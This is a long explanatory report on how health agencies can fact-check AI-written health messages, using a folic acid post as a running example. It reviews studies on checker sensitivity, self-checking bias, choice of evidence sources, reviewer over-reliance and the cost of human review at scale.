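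For the folic acid post, a search of the two CDC pages would find the recommended dose, the 50–70% estimate and the descriptions of the vitamin and the birth defects. The pages also mention two large trials from the 1990s, which showed that folic acid lowered the risk. Neither trial is recent, and the pages don't give a 95% figure for either, but a careless checker could still accept one as the "recent study."

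### Deciding whether the evidence settles the claim

A language model then compares each claim with the retrieved passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved. The CDC pages support four of the six claims, including the dose. They contradict the claim that folic acid prevents 95% of neural tube defects. Whether a recent study reported that figure is unresolved, because a study can exist without appearing on a CDC page.

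Many systems give only two verdicts. The one built by Vladika, Domres and their team labels each claim true or false, and FActScore labels it supported or not supported. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim with no retrieved support can get the same label as a false one. An agency needs to tell these cases apart because it has to correct a claim that the evidence contradicts, but may only have to look for more evidence on one that is unsettled.

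"Not settled" can have two meanings. Vladika and Matthes describe two sets of test claims that use a similar label. In one set, it means that the document collection contains nothing relevant, which more searching could solve. In the other, it means that clinical trials give no conclusive answer, and the message should tell readers that the answer is uncertain.

Evidence sometimes supports only part of a claim. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives such claims a partial score and cites research by Wührl and colleagues in which evidence only partly supported 62.4% of medical claims. The CDC pages support the post's statement that folic acid prevents neural tube defects, and a lenient checker might approve the 95% claim on that basis. The instructions for this step should therefore require every number and condition in the claim to match the evidence.

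### Revising, blocking or asking a person

After the verdicts, software can rewrite the message, block it or send it to an employee. Vladika, Domres and their team had a model rewrite each false claim and check it again, up to three times, before revising the full answer. This used about ten times as many tokens as writing the original answer, which adds cost and delay. An error in one step can carry over into the next, since a language model performs every step.

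A health department could combine the three responses. It might block any draft with a contradicted dose, let the software correct other contradicted claims, and send unsettled claims to an employee. In the folic acid post, the software would replace the exaggerated percentage with the CDC estimate. An employee would search for the "recent study," fail to find it and delete the mention. The post would then read:

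> Want a healthy baby? Folic acid is a B vitamin that helps your body make new cells. Take 400 micrograms every day. It could prevent 50–70% of cases of spina bifida and anencephaly, which are serious birth defects of the brain and spine. Your future family will thank you!

The revised post still doesn't tell women to start before they become pregnant. The software checks claims in the text, and the text contains no claim about timing.

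| Part of the original post | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Correct dose | Passes at the verdict step, if the earlier filter keeps advice |
| Exaggerated percentage | The verdict step catches it and the software corrects it |
| "Recent study" | The search finds no match, and an employee removes it |
| Missing advice on timing | No step looks for it, so it slips through |

A strict checker might detect the missing timing by chance. The CDC's 50–70% estimate applies only to women who take folic acid before and during early pregnancy, so the checker could mark the new sentence as partly supported. The checker would not have had this clue if the software had deleted the percentage.

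### The factual precision score

Researchers often summarize the verdicts as a factual precision score:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The original post scores 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%. If the checker overlooks the timing condition, all five claims in the revised post count as supported, and it scores 100%. Min and colleagues calculate a model's FActScore by averaging this figure over many of its answers, leaving out questions it does not answer.

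A message can get a perfect score and still be incomplete. Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The folic acid post is also incomplete, and a reader who relies on it could miss the weeks when the vitamin matters most.

The score also gives every claim the same weight. Suppose the original post had one extra sentence that called folic acid vitamin B6 instead of B9. Few readers would come to harm. If the extra sentence instead told women to wait for a positive pregnancy test before starting folic acid, it could leave a baby unprotected. Either version would score 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. A minimum score is therefore a poor rule for releasing messages, since a leaflet with 49 correct claims and one dangerous dose would score 98%.

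Padding a post with true claims also raises its score. If the original post also mentioned that leafy greens, beans and oranges contain folate and that folate is vitamin B9, it would score 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, even though none of its faults had been fixed. Amatya and colleagues found many true but irrelevant claims in long generated answers. When they stopped giving credit for these, precision fell by 4–7 percentage points for biographies and by 11–15 points for answers to other factual requests. Their relevance filter also rejected some relevant claims, so the real effect is probably smaller.

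To detect omissions, someone has to list what the message should contain. *MedProbeBench* (2026) checks generated medical guidelines this way, by comparing their claims with those in a reference guideline. For folic acid, a health department might require three points: the daily dose, starting at least a month before conception, and asking a doctor about a higher dose after an affected pregnancy. The post covers one of the three, so the department would see that the timing is missing. Writing the list takes expert time, but the department could reuse it for every folic acid post until the guidance changed.

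Some scores that researchers call "recall" would not detect the omission. Amatya and colleagues used one that divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target, such as 20, so a long post could reach the target with facts about vegetables.

### Choosing the evidence

Min and colleagues count a claim as supported if a chosen source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. The choice of source can change the score a great deal. Huang and colleagues checked answers that a model had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit. The doctors' original replies supported about 93% of the claims, but a collection of medical literature supported only 63%. In Amatya's test, passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two-fifths of the biographical claims that web search supported.

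An agency has three main options:

| Evidence | Coverage | Freshness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Widest, including local news and new rumors | Can include pages published the same day | False pages can count as support |
| Research papers | Good for specialized claims, poor for local services and everyday advice | Includes new studies, but a downloaded copy soon goes out of date | One study can outweigh a review of many |
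| Closed library of approved guidance | Only subjects that someone has added | As current as its last update | True claims can come back as unsettled |

Vladika and Matthes ran the same checking procedure with PubMed, Wikipedia and Google search results. They scored the verdicts with F1, a measure that falls when a system approves false claims or rejects true ones. On 327 claims about everyday health, the best scores were 76.5 out of 100 with Wikipedia, 74.5 with Google and 72.0 with PubMed. On two sets of specialized research claims, PubMed scored about one point higher than Wikipedia. These differences are small and might change with newer models, but individual errors help explain the pattern. For a claim that ginkgo relieves tinnitus, PubMed returned a 1998 paper that described ginkgo as a treatment, while Wikipedia returned a summary of systematic reviews that had found no evidence that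 it works.

The researchers downloaded a 2022 copy of PubMed's abstracts and a May 2023 copy of Wikipedia. An agency that did the same would have to keep replacing the files, or its checker would reject claims based on newer guidance.

Searching the live web avoids that problem but introduces circular evidence. Google did well on the research claims partly because it could find the sentences the claims were based on. A search for a rumor can also return pages that repeat it. In early 2024, a web search for bixonimania would have found support for the invented disease.

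A closed library keeps such pages out, but the checker can miss errors if the library lacks the relevant information. The CDC's current folic acid page doesn't contain a percentage. If a department's library held only that page, the checker would mark the 95% claim as unsettled instead of contradicted. The 50–70% estimate is on the archived page, which a library limited to current guidance would probably leave out. A department could search its library first and use research papers only for unsettled claims, with an employee judging whether those papers are good enough.

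### When the authorities disagree

Official sources differ even on folic acid. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 400 to 800 micrograms a day, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Folic Acid Supplementation for the Prevention of Neural Tube Defects*. If the post recommended 800 micrograms, software with only the CDC page in its library could label it "contradicted", while software with the task force's recommendation would find support for it. The disagreement matters little to readers, since most prenatal vitamins contain 800 to 1,000 micrograms, according to MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site. But the software could give the post the same "contradicted" label as a post recommending a dangerous dose.

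Counting sources doesn't resolve conflicts between them, because the one source that disagrees may be the most recent. Vladika and Matthes let the majority of ten retrieved documents decide each verdict, and they acknowledge that this hides how much the documents disagree.

The choice of library matters more when guidance is politically contested. *Kennedy’s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* (August 2026), from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a US consumer advocacy group, reported that the Trump administration was carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines. President Trump had publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, but Health Secretary Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link. Federal vaccine policy has changed often enough that CSPI publishes a regular list of the most significant changes, *The Straight Shot* (2026).

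If a county's library copied federal pages automatically, each change to those pages would immediately alter the checker's verdicts. A post that passed on Monday could fail on Tuesday with no new medical evidence. If another county relied on a medical society that rejected the change, the same post would keep passing there, and the checker might contradict current federal advice. The software would be working correctly in both counties, because each verdict would match that county's library.

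A department can make this choice openly by naming the authorities it uses for each subject and recording the library's date with every verdict. It can also add a separate verdict for claims on which approved sources disagree. Those claims would go to a named official, who might follow one authority or tell readers about the disagreement.

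## How accurate are automated fact-checks of health claims?

Automated fact-checks miss many false health claims, and some also reject a large share of true ones. In a validation published in September 2026, Vladika and colleagues' system for medical questions caught only about half of the false claims on three of the four question sets, though it almost never rejected a true one. Other checkers flag most of the correct text they are given.

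A checker's sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it passes. Because most claims are true, a checker can have high overall accuracy and still have poor sensitivity. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of text in which 10% of claims are false. A program that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, so a useful checker has to be right more often than that.

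### From claims to messages

Suppose a health department generates 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Its checker catches 90% of false claims and passes 90% of true ones. These numbers are only an illustration:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All claims | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only about a third of the claims the checker flags are false, even though it judges 90% of claims correctly. It wrongly flags 10% of true claims, and true claims are so common that these mistaken flags outnumber the correct ones.

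If each message makes six claims, like the folic acid post, and errors are independent, about 26% of messages (1 − 0.95⁶) would contain at least one false claim before checking. Among messages whose six claims all pass, about 3% (1 − (855/860)⁶) would still contain one.

That is a large improvement, but only 40% of the messages (0.86⁶) would pass. Even a message with no errors would have a 47% chance of being flagged at least once. Errors may also cluster, as they did in Grok-4's reference lists. If the 50 false claims came in groups of three, only about 10% of the messages would contain any false claims before checking.

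### Cancer and neurology answers

Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 215 medical questions, split the answers into 1,825 claims, check each claim and rewrite the ones it judged false. Medical evaluators then assessed the verdicts and compared the answers before and after the rewriting.

| Questions | False claims caught | True claims passed | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
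| 50 on prostate cancer, used to adjust the system | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer board | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The results in the first row are probably too favorable, because the researchers used those questions to refine their instructions. The other sensitivities are uncertain because GPT-4o made few errors to catch; the 60 new questions probably produced fewer than 20 false claims.

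Answers to the real cases improved most, probably because no guideline passage contained a ready-made answer and the first drafts had more to fix. A typical public health post is more like the simpler questions, for which most answers stayed the same.

When the system had correctly identified an error, rewriting improved at least 92% of the claims in every set. Rewriting was riskier when the system had wrongly flagged a true claim. In the cancer board cases, 17% of those claims became false after rewriting, although there were few of them. An agency could avoid this by having the software suggest corrections without applying them.

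The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's summary comes from one model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used to adjust the system. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on the same questions and 25% on the cancer board cases. Other models did worse overall. OpenBioLLM, which has extra medical training, caught a third of its false claims, and the procedure made 10% of its answers worse and 4% better.

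An agency can partly choose between missing false claims and raising false alarms. When the researchers gave GPT-4o no worked examples, it caught 44% of false claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right.

The rates from the cancer board cases give a very different result from the 90% example. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, the checker would catch 23 of them and miss 27, and it would wrongly flag about 10 true claims. About 82% of six-claim messages would pass, and about 16% of those would still contain at least one false claim.

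The researchers also tested 16 models on 135 questions about patient cases. GPT-4o scored the answers against 1,337 criteria drawn from medical guidelines. Fact-checking raised every model's score, and smaller models gained more. The small Llama 3.2 3B rose from 20.2 to 24.6, while GPT-4o rose from 25.4 to 26.5. Among newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 16.0 to 17.6, though its scores may be low because the instructions were written for GPT models.

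A simpler method, in which the model criticizes and revises its whole answer, raised GPT-4o's score more than fact-checking did, to 28.3. It worked about as well as fact-checking for the Gemini models and much less well for the small Llama model. An agency with a large model might therefore get equally good text without splitting it into claims, but it would lose the record of which guideline passage supports each claim.

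### Newer models and harder text

Newer models don't always check health claims more accurately. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 276 medical answers whose claims physicians had already labeled true or false. The models judged the claims from memory and were scored out of 100 using F1 for false claims, which both missed errors and false alarms lower. On atomic claims, which each state a single fact, GPT-5.4 scored 32 and the much older GPT-4o scored 34. The two were also close on a separate set of short consumer health claims, where GPT-5.4 scored 67 and GPT-4o scored 69. But GPT-5.4 did clearly better on a set of answers to research questions, half of them made up, scoring 69 to GPT-4o's 56.

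Splitting the text into separate claims caused part of the difficulty. A claim that a patient's sodium is low is hard to judge without the measured value, and "A because B" can be wrong even when A and B are both true. Iqbal and colleagues therefore grouped related claims so that each kept its conditions and reasons, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 32 to 43. About 14% of the groups were false, so a program that flagged every group would have scored 24.

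Letting the model search the web and PubMed hardly changed its score on a held-out part of the set (49.1 without search, 49.7 with it). Letting it decline to judge uncertain claims helped more. It scored 55.2 on the 61% of claims where it was most confident, but someone else would have to check the other 39%.

Some checkers flag most correct texts as wrong. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half with one error. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91% of the texts with errors, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. Discussion among several AI agents raised these figures to 98% and 83%. The researchers suspect that such discussions favor new objections, because an agent that proposes an error contributes more to the debate than one that agrees the text is correct.

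Retrieval reduced the false alarms. When given three related texts, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 87% of the texts with errors and about 49% of the correct ones. However, those related texts came from the same sources as the test texts. When they came from medical journals and guidelines instead, the model identified fewer of the errors than it had without retrieval, apparently because many of the retrieved passages were only loosely relevant.

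The researchers deliberately made these texts difficult by removing every text that all seven of their screening models judged correctly. Three medical professionals averaged an F1 of 75, not far above the best model's 71. The models also sometimes flagged a text for the wrong reason. GPT-4o's score fell from 67 to 53 when it had to locate the error as well as detect it. An employee who trusted such a flag could change a true sentence and leave the false one in place.

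Accuracy varied widely between models in one of the newest comparisons. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* compared models' ratings of cancer immunotherapy videos with those of specialists. Of the 55 videos that the specialists considered inadequate, ChatGPT-5.5 approved 6 and Gemini approved 43. Claude approved few inadequate videos but rejected about a quarter of the adequate ones. The ratings covered whole videos, including how well viewers could act on the advice, so the results aren't error rates for single claims.

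### Languages, topics and sources

In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven models on 1,975 claims about food and health that UK or EU regulators had authorized. They tested the claims in 21 languages, using GPT-4o mini to translate them. On average, the models accepted about 97% of the claims in English and 98% in Portuguese, but 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Acceptance tended to be lower in languages whose grammar differed more from English.

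All these claims were true, so a program that approved everything would have scored 100%. The results show how often the models rejected true claims in each language, but not how many false ones they would have caught. The gap between languages would still matter to an agency because, if errors were independent, a correct leaflet with six claims would have about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm in English and about a 50% chance in Persian.

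The same models did much worse on 9,088 public health claims, mostly from the United States, that journalists had labeled true or false. The best models misjudged about 28% of them, and the worst, Phi-4, misjudged about 44%. In the original collection, about 63% of the claims labeled true or false were true. A program that called every claim true would therefore have been wrong about 37% of the time, less often than Phi-4.

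The models did best on COVID-19 and worst on general health. Garg and Fetzer suggest that developers trained their models heavily against pandemic myths. An agency that tests a checker on famous rumors may overestimate how well it will work on everyday leaflets.

The differences by source are harder to trust. The models made fewer errors on claims linked to the CDC and Fox News than on those linked to the journal Nature, perhaps because short statements credited to one source are easier to judge than summaries of several findings. But in the paper's analysis adjusting for topic and reading level, claims linked to Nature were more likely to get a correct verdict than those linked to the CDC.

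The researchers tested all seven models without retrieval and left out reasoning models because of their cost. Current models with retrieval would probably make fewer errors, but someone would have to test whether the gaps between languages have closed.

Some evidence suggests that automated fact-checking still has gaps in African languages. For *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built health claims from WHO articles in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Search programs had more trouble finding the right documents on health than on news and culture, and language models did not verify claims reliably. Adding three worked examples to the prompt improved one model's performance by up to 43%, so an agency may be able to improve a weak checker cheaply.

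Misleading evidence also reduces the accuracy of automated fact-checks more in some languages than in others. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested 190 claims, not specifically about health, in English, German, Greek and Romanian. When Shah edited the evidence to make it misleading, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 80% to 17% in English. The losses were larger in languages with less training text. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much of the gap between languages. A health department could translate a Swahili leaflet into English and check that version, but a translation error could hide a mistake in the leaflet or cause a false alarm.

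### A model checking its own answer

The easiest way to check a draft is to ask the model that wrote it to check it. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) tried this in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*. Their invented patient was a 23-year-old woman who thinks she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o answered her question and then checked its own answer, which three pharmacists also checked by hand.

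GPT-4o took 42 seconds, found 13 claims and rated them all true. The pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes, found 16 claims and rated 13 true and three mostly true. The researchers put the agreement at 86%, but the disagreements concerned the most important advice. Early in its answer, GPT-4o told the woman to stop taking isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end it told her to stop immediately, which the pharmacists considered correct. GPT-4o missed this contradiction even when the researchers asked it to look for inconsistencies. It also approved its own advice on folic acid, which the pharmacists thought understated the vitamin's importance.

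The answer contained no claim that the pharmacists rated false, so this part of the study couldn't show whether GPT-4o would catch one. In a second test, GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 separate statements about medicines, half of them false, and OpenBioLLM agreed on 19. Ten false statements are too few to establish high sensitivity, because a checker that misses one false claim in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. They were also short and about single drugs, such as the claim that sumatriptan treats dizziness and drowsiness, and are probably easier to judge than advice whose timing depends on a test result.

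The largest use of such a check was outside health. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that chatbots had made while arguing about British politics. To validate the ratings, two professional fact-checkers independently assessed 198 messages written by another version of GPT-4o. The automated accuracy scores correlated with the professionals' average at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the number of claims in each message, the correlation was 0.87.

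That is good evidence that the software could tell more accurate messages from less accurate ones, but weaker evidence for releasing a single health message. The researchers chose messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to raise a correlation. A constant error also doesn't lower a correlation. If the software rated every message 20 points too high, the correlation could still be perfect, but a rule that released everything rated 80 or higher would let through messages that deserved 60. Political claims also rarely depend on a dose or a patient's condition.

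### When the writer and checker share errors

A model is less likely to catch an error in its own text if the cause of the error is still present. For example, a model that learned the old advice to delay giving babies peanuts may include it in a leaflet and then approve the leaflet for the same reason. Checking with a different model may not help, because that model may have learned the same advice. Retrieval won't help either if the writing and checking models both rely on the same outdated page.

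In the example with 50 false claims, suppose the checker catches 90% of errors in general but only 50% of those it shares with the writer. If all 50 are shared errors, the checker misses 25 instead of 5, and the percentage of approved six-claim messages that contain a falsehood rises from about 3% to about 16%.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect with questions about medical images. They collected wrong answers from six small open-weight models and had each model judge all of them, without telling it which model had written each one. They adjusted for how readily each model accepted wrong answers in general and how often each wrong answer was accepted by all the models. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. At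 those odds, a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did little good, because in 79% of cases the model gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. The researchers got better results by having the model identify a specific visible difference between two possible answers and then look for it without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. For a leaflet, a similar check might have the checker find the daily dose on the CDC page without seeing the dose in the draft, though nobody has shown that this works as well for text.

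Checks can be more accurate when the checker is a different model from the one that wrote the answer. *PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, measured how well checkers separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 when it checked other models' answers, while models checking their own averaged 0.73. Some of that gain probably came from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model, since it scored 0.80 even on its own answers and the others scored about 0.65 on theirs.

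A second model from another company can still make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

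Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 tend to make errors on the same items. Each model chose the better of two answers at least 91% of the time, on questions that were mostly not about health, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two checkers are each wrong on 8% of items, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, but on nearly 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

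Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (correlation 0.07), but small models make many more errors of their own. A majority vote of the three leading models was 93% accurate, compared with 92% for a mixed panel of 11 models. A second checker that makes different errors is therefore useful only if it is also accurate.

A health agency could adapt Jin's test to its own messages. It would have two models write drafts from the same requests, and experts would identify the false claims without knowing which model wrote them. Each model would then check all the false claims. The results might look like these invented ones:

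| | Misses among model A's false claims | Misses among model B's false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as checker | 40% | 15% |
| Model B as checker | 20% | 45% |

Each model misses far more of its own false claims than of the other's, which indicates that it makes the same errors when checking as when writing. Leniency alone would make model A miss many false claims from both models, and if model A's errors were only harder to spot, both models would miss more of them.

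The main difficulty is finding enough real errors. If 3% of claims are false, experts would have to review more than 3,000 claims from each model to collect 100 false ones. Inserting errors by hand would be quicker and would measure general sensitivity, but it wouldn't reveal this problem, because neither model would have made those errors.

The agency needs a separate test for errors that the checker misses because it uses the same sources as the writer. The agency can check the same false claims twice, once against the library that the writer used and once against a library that someone else compiled from original guidance. If the writer took an old vaccination schedule from the first library, a check against that library will miss the outdated age, but a check against the second should flag it.

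## What can human reviewers catch, and can they keep up?

Human reviewers can catch errors that software isn't programmed to detect, such as a message that fails to say when to start taking a vitamin. They can keep up with a campaign of a few hundred messages, but not with a million separately worded ones. An agency that wants a million versions has to restrict how the wording varies, have people read only some of the messages, or both.

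### An editor and 1,000 folic acid tweets

In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*, Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022) ran one of the earliest tests of machine-written health messages. They further trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model much older than ChatGPT, on 11,311 tweets about folic acid. The model then wrote 1,000 new tweets within minutes. Some made false statements about birth defects or about how much folic acid foods contain. The paper's examples of bad output include advice to take four pounds of folic acid a day.

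The researchers drew 60 of the 1,000 tweets at random, and an editor cut these to 30, rejecting copies of the training tweets, claims that were false under CDC guidelines, and problematic advice. A second person agreed with the selection. Then 129 students rated the 30 tweets alongside 30 real ones, without knowing which were which. The AI tweets averaged 3.57 out of 5 for quality and the real ones 3.30.

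These ratings don't measure the quality of the raw output, because the students never saw the tweets that the editor had rejected. If 12 of the 60 had contained false claims, the editor would have removed them all without the students knowing. At that rate, about 200 of the original 1,000 tweets would have contained false claims. The students rated how clear and suitable the tweets were and did not check facts. Nobody had edited the real tweets, and Schmälzle and Wilcox say that the comparison does not show AI messages to be better.

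The editor's choices don't show an error rate either. The paper doesn't list how many tweets the editor rejected for each reason, so the 30 left out may include many harmless copies.

Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for health message generation*, repeated the exercise with Bloom, which needed only the opening words of a message, such as "Folic acid during pregnancy." It wrote 600 messages in a little over an hour. The researchers drew 60 at random and kept 30, discarding those with clearly false information, unverifiable sources, references to foreign organizations, or recipes. This time, they compared the AI messages with the 30 most retweeted human ones, half of which came from official bodies such as the CDC and the WHO. Students and a separate group of 40 women aged 25 to 35 both rated the AI messages higher, but again they rated only messages that had passed a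 human check.

Two examples in Lim and Schmälzle's paper contain errors that a reviewer could easily miss. One discarded message cited a meta-analysis for "the recommended intake of 400 mg/day." They cite it as an example of an unverifiable source and don't mention that 400 milligrams is a thousand times the recommended dose of folic acid, though the unit may be a typing error in the paper. The other message, which they use to show how natural the text sounds, says that every woman needs folic acid daily but "even more women need it in their first trimester." That is illogical, and a reader might conclude that the vitamin matters mostly after pregnancy begins. A wrong word is much easier to notice, as in the message that called folic acid one of the most important "invitations" in our diet.

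Newer models made writing even cheaper. Harrison, Lapteva and Bibin (2024), in *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development*, had GPT-3.5 write 1,150 text messages encouraging people with type 2 diabetes to take their medication. Developing the instructions cost about $10, and generating the full set cost seven cents. Software measured the messages' length, reading level and variety, but not their safety. About 90% fit in a single 160-character text, and 81% met the target reading level when the researchers excluded the word "medication". They left expert review to later work.

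An expert would probably have changed some of the published example messages. One recommends taking medication with a meal or snack to prevent an upset stomach. That is good advice for metformin, but people who take semaglutide tablets need to take them on an empty stomach. Another congratulates readers on sticking to their medication, although the sender may not know whether they have.

The pharmacists who checked GPT-4o's answer about isotretinoin took a little over a minute per claim. At that speed, an expert would need more than 20 hours to check all 1,150 messages, even if each message made only one claim.

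### Review procedures for health agencies

*AI in Action*, a September 2025 webinar from the Public Health Communications Collaborative (PHCC), gives US health communicators a checklist whose initials spell HEALTH. The table applies the checklist to the folic acid post that made the exaggerated 95% claim and cited an untraceable "recent study."

| Check | Requirement | What a reviewer could do with the post |
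|---|---|---|
| Human review | A named person signs off | A nurse approves the final text under her own name |
| Evidence | Claims trace to trusted sources | Replace the 95% with the CDC's estimate and delete the "recent study" |
| Audience first | Plain language and cultural fit | Ask a few readers whether they understand "micrograms" |
| Language access | Translation and readability | Have a Spanish speaker check the translated dose |
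| Transparency | Disclosure of AI assistance when it is material | Decide whether to say that a model wrote the draft |
| Harm check | A search for effects on real communities | Ask what would happen to a woman who followed the post exactly |

A reviewer doing the harm check could notice the missing advice on timing, which the automated fact-check missed. The reviewer would need to know that timing matters, but wouldn't need a list of required points.

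Naming one approver makes it harder for employees to assume that someone else checked the numbers. But a communications officer may not recognize a wrong dose, and a pharmacist may not notice that a sentence will confuse teenagers. Schmälzle and Wilcox therefore recommend supervision by both medical and communication experts.

Other speakers at the webinar recommended review boards, a written policy on what staff may use AI for, tests on data with known answers, and trying messages on their audience before launch. They also recommended tracking versions. For each post, a department could record the model and instructions it used, the sources, the reviewer's changes and the approver's name. If the vaccination schedule changed, staff could then find every post that relied on the old one.

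The slides give no guidance on how long a review should take, what share of errors reviewers should catch, or what to do when there are more messages than staff can read. A department could follow the checklist and still publish errors if the approver had to approve 200 posts by Friday. Even prominent documents can be published without a basic check, as happened when the "Make America Healthy Again" report cited studies that don't exist.

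### How many errors do people notice?

There is little direct evidence on how many errors health agency staff catch in generated drafts. Tests in other settings suggest that expert review is useful but far from perfect. Three medical professionals scored only slightly higher than the best model on the deliberately difficult Chinese medical texts. In the isotretinoin answer, the pharmacists noticed a contradiction that GPT-4o missed.

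Ordinary readers recognized most of GPT-3's false tweets, but they knew to expect some. An employee who has just read 80 correct leaflets has less reason to expect an error in the next one, and may read it less carefully.

Fluent writing makes errors harder for reviewers to catch because clumsy wording is a useful warning sign. Schmälzle and Wilcox thought that false tweets were easy to spot in practice, which may have been true of a model that told people to "drink 4 breads" of folic acid a day. A newer model makes fewer errors, but when it gets a dose wrong, the sentence is likely to be well written.

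A department can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into some drafts, then removing any the reviewers miss before publication. If they catch 15 of 20 wrong doses, the best estimate is that they catch 75% of such errors, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The department would also need to insert other kinds of error, because reviewers who are good at spotting wrong doses may still overlook missing advice.

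### Relying too much on the software

A reviewer who sees that software has approved a message may check it less carefully. Accepting the software's result without enough checking is called over-reliance.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. Overall, the fact-checks did not make people better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more. The participants were members of the public judging political news with help from an early chatbot, so the effect might be smaller among nurses checking vaccine posts.

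Over-reliance could make a review with software worse than one without it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain an error, and the software catches half of them, about the rate that Vladika's team found on three sets of medical questions. Staff correct those 25 messages. The other numbers in this table are invented:

| Review | Share of remaining errors the reviewer catches | Messages still wrong |
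|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, no software | 80% of 50 | 10 |
| Software, then a careful reviewer | 80% of 25 | 5 |
| Software, then a reviewer who skims approved messages | 20% of 25 | 20 |

A department could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the software's. It could also show them the guideline passage for each claim instead of a green check mark, so they can compare it with the draft. Some of the inserted test errors should be in messages marked as approved, because reviewers are most likely to skim those.

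### Can anyone review a million versions?

DeVerna and colleagues object that agencies cannot feasibly check millions of individualized variants, and they are right if every variant is a new text. At the pharmacists' speed, a message with six claims takes nearly seven minutes to check, so a million messages would take about 112,500 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. A large national agency could perhaps hire 60 reviewers for a year, but a county health department could not, and the guidance might change before the reviewers finished.

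However, many personalized messages don't need new facts. A folic acid campaign might change the greeting, the example and the nearest clinic while giving nearly everyone the same advice. The department can then approve the parts instead of every combination.

Suppose reviewers approve 10 opening sentences for different audiences, 5 versions of the advice, 20 closing sentences and a list of 1,000 clinics. Software can combine these into a million messages (10 × 5 × 20 × 1,000), but the reviewers only have to read 35 sentences and check one list of clinics.

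Reviewers also have to check which openings fit with which advice. An opening for women who have had a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect must not be followed by advice to take the usual dose of folic acid, which is too low for those planning another pregnancy. There are only 50 pairs of openings and advice, so one expert could check them all in a day.

The protection depends on keeping the approved wording fixed. A model that is allowed to reword sentences even slightly could change "before pregnancy" to "during pregnancy." Software can prevent this by rejecting any message that does not exactly match the approved parts. Each translation needs its own review because it is also new wording. The department loses some personalization, since a fixed set of sentences can't respond to one woman's question about her epilepsy medicine.

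When messages have to vary more freely, a department can give the riskiest ones the most attention. PHCC's webinar mentions risk-based criteria without specifying them, and Peng and Feng also propose stricter safeguards where the possible harm is greater. A simple version might look like this:

| Risk | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Clinic opening hours | Software compares them with the clinic's records, and staff read a sample |
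| Medium | General advice on handwashing | A trained employee reads every version |
| High | Doses, pregnancy or stopping a medicine | A subject expert reads every version, and a named official approves it |

If 2% of a million messages were high-risk, experts would have 20,000 to read. If each message made six claims, the review would take about 2,250 hours, or a little more than a year of work for one person. This would be expensive but possible for a large agency.

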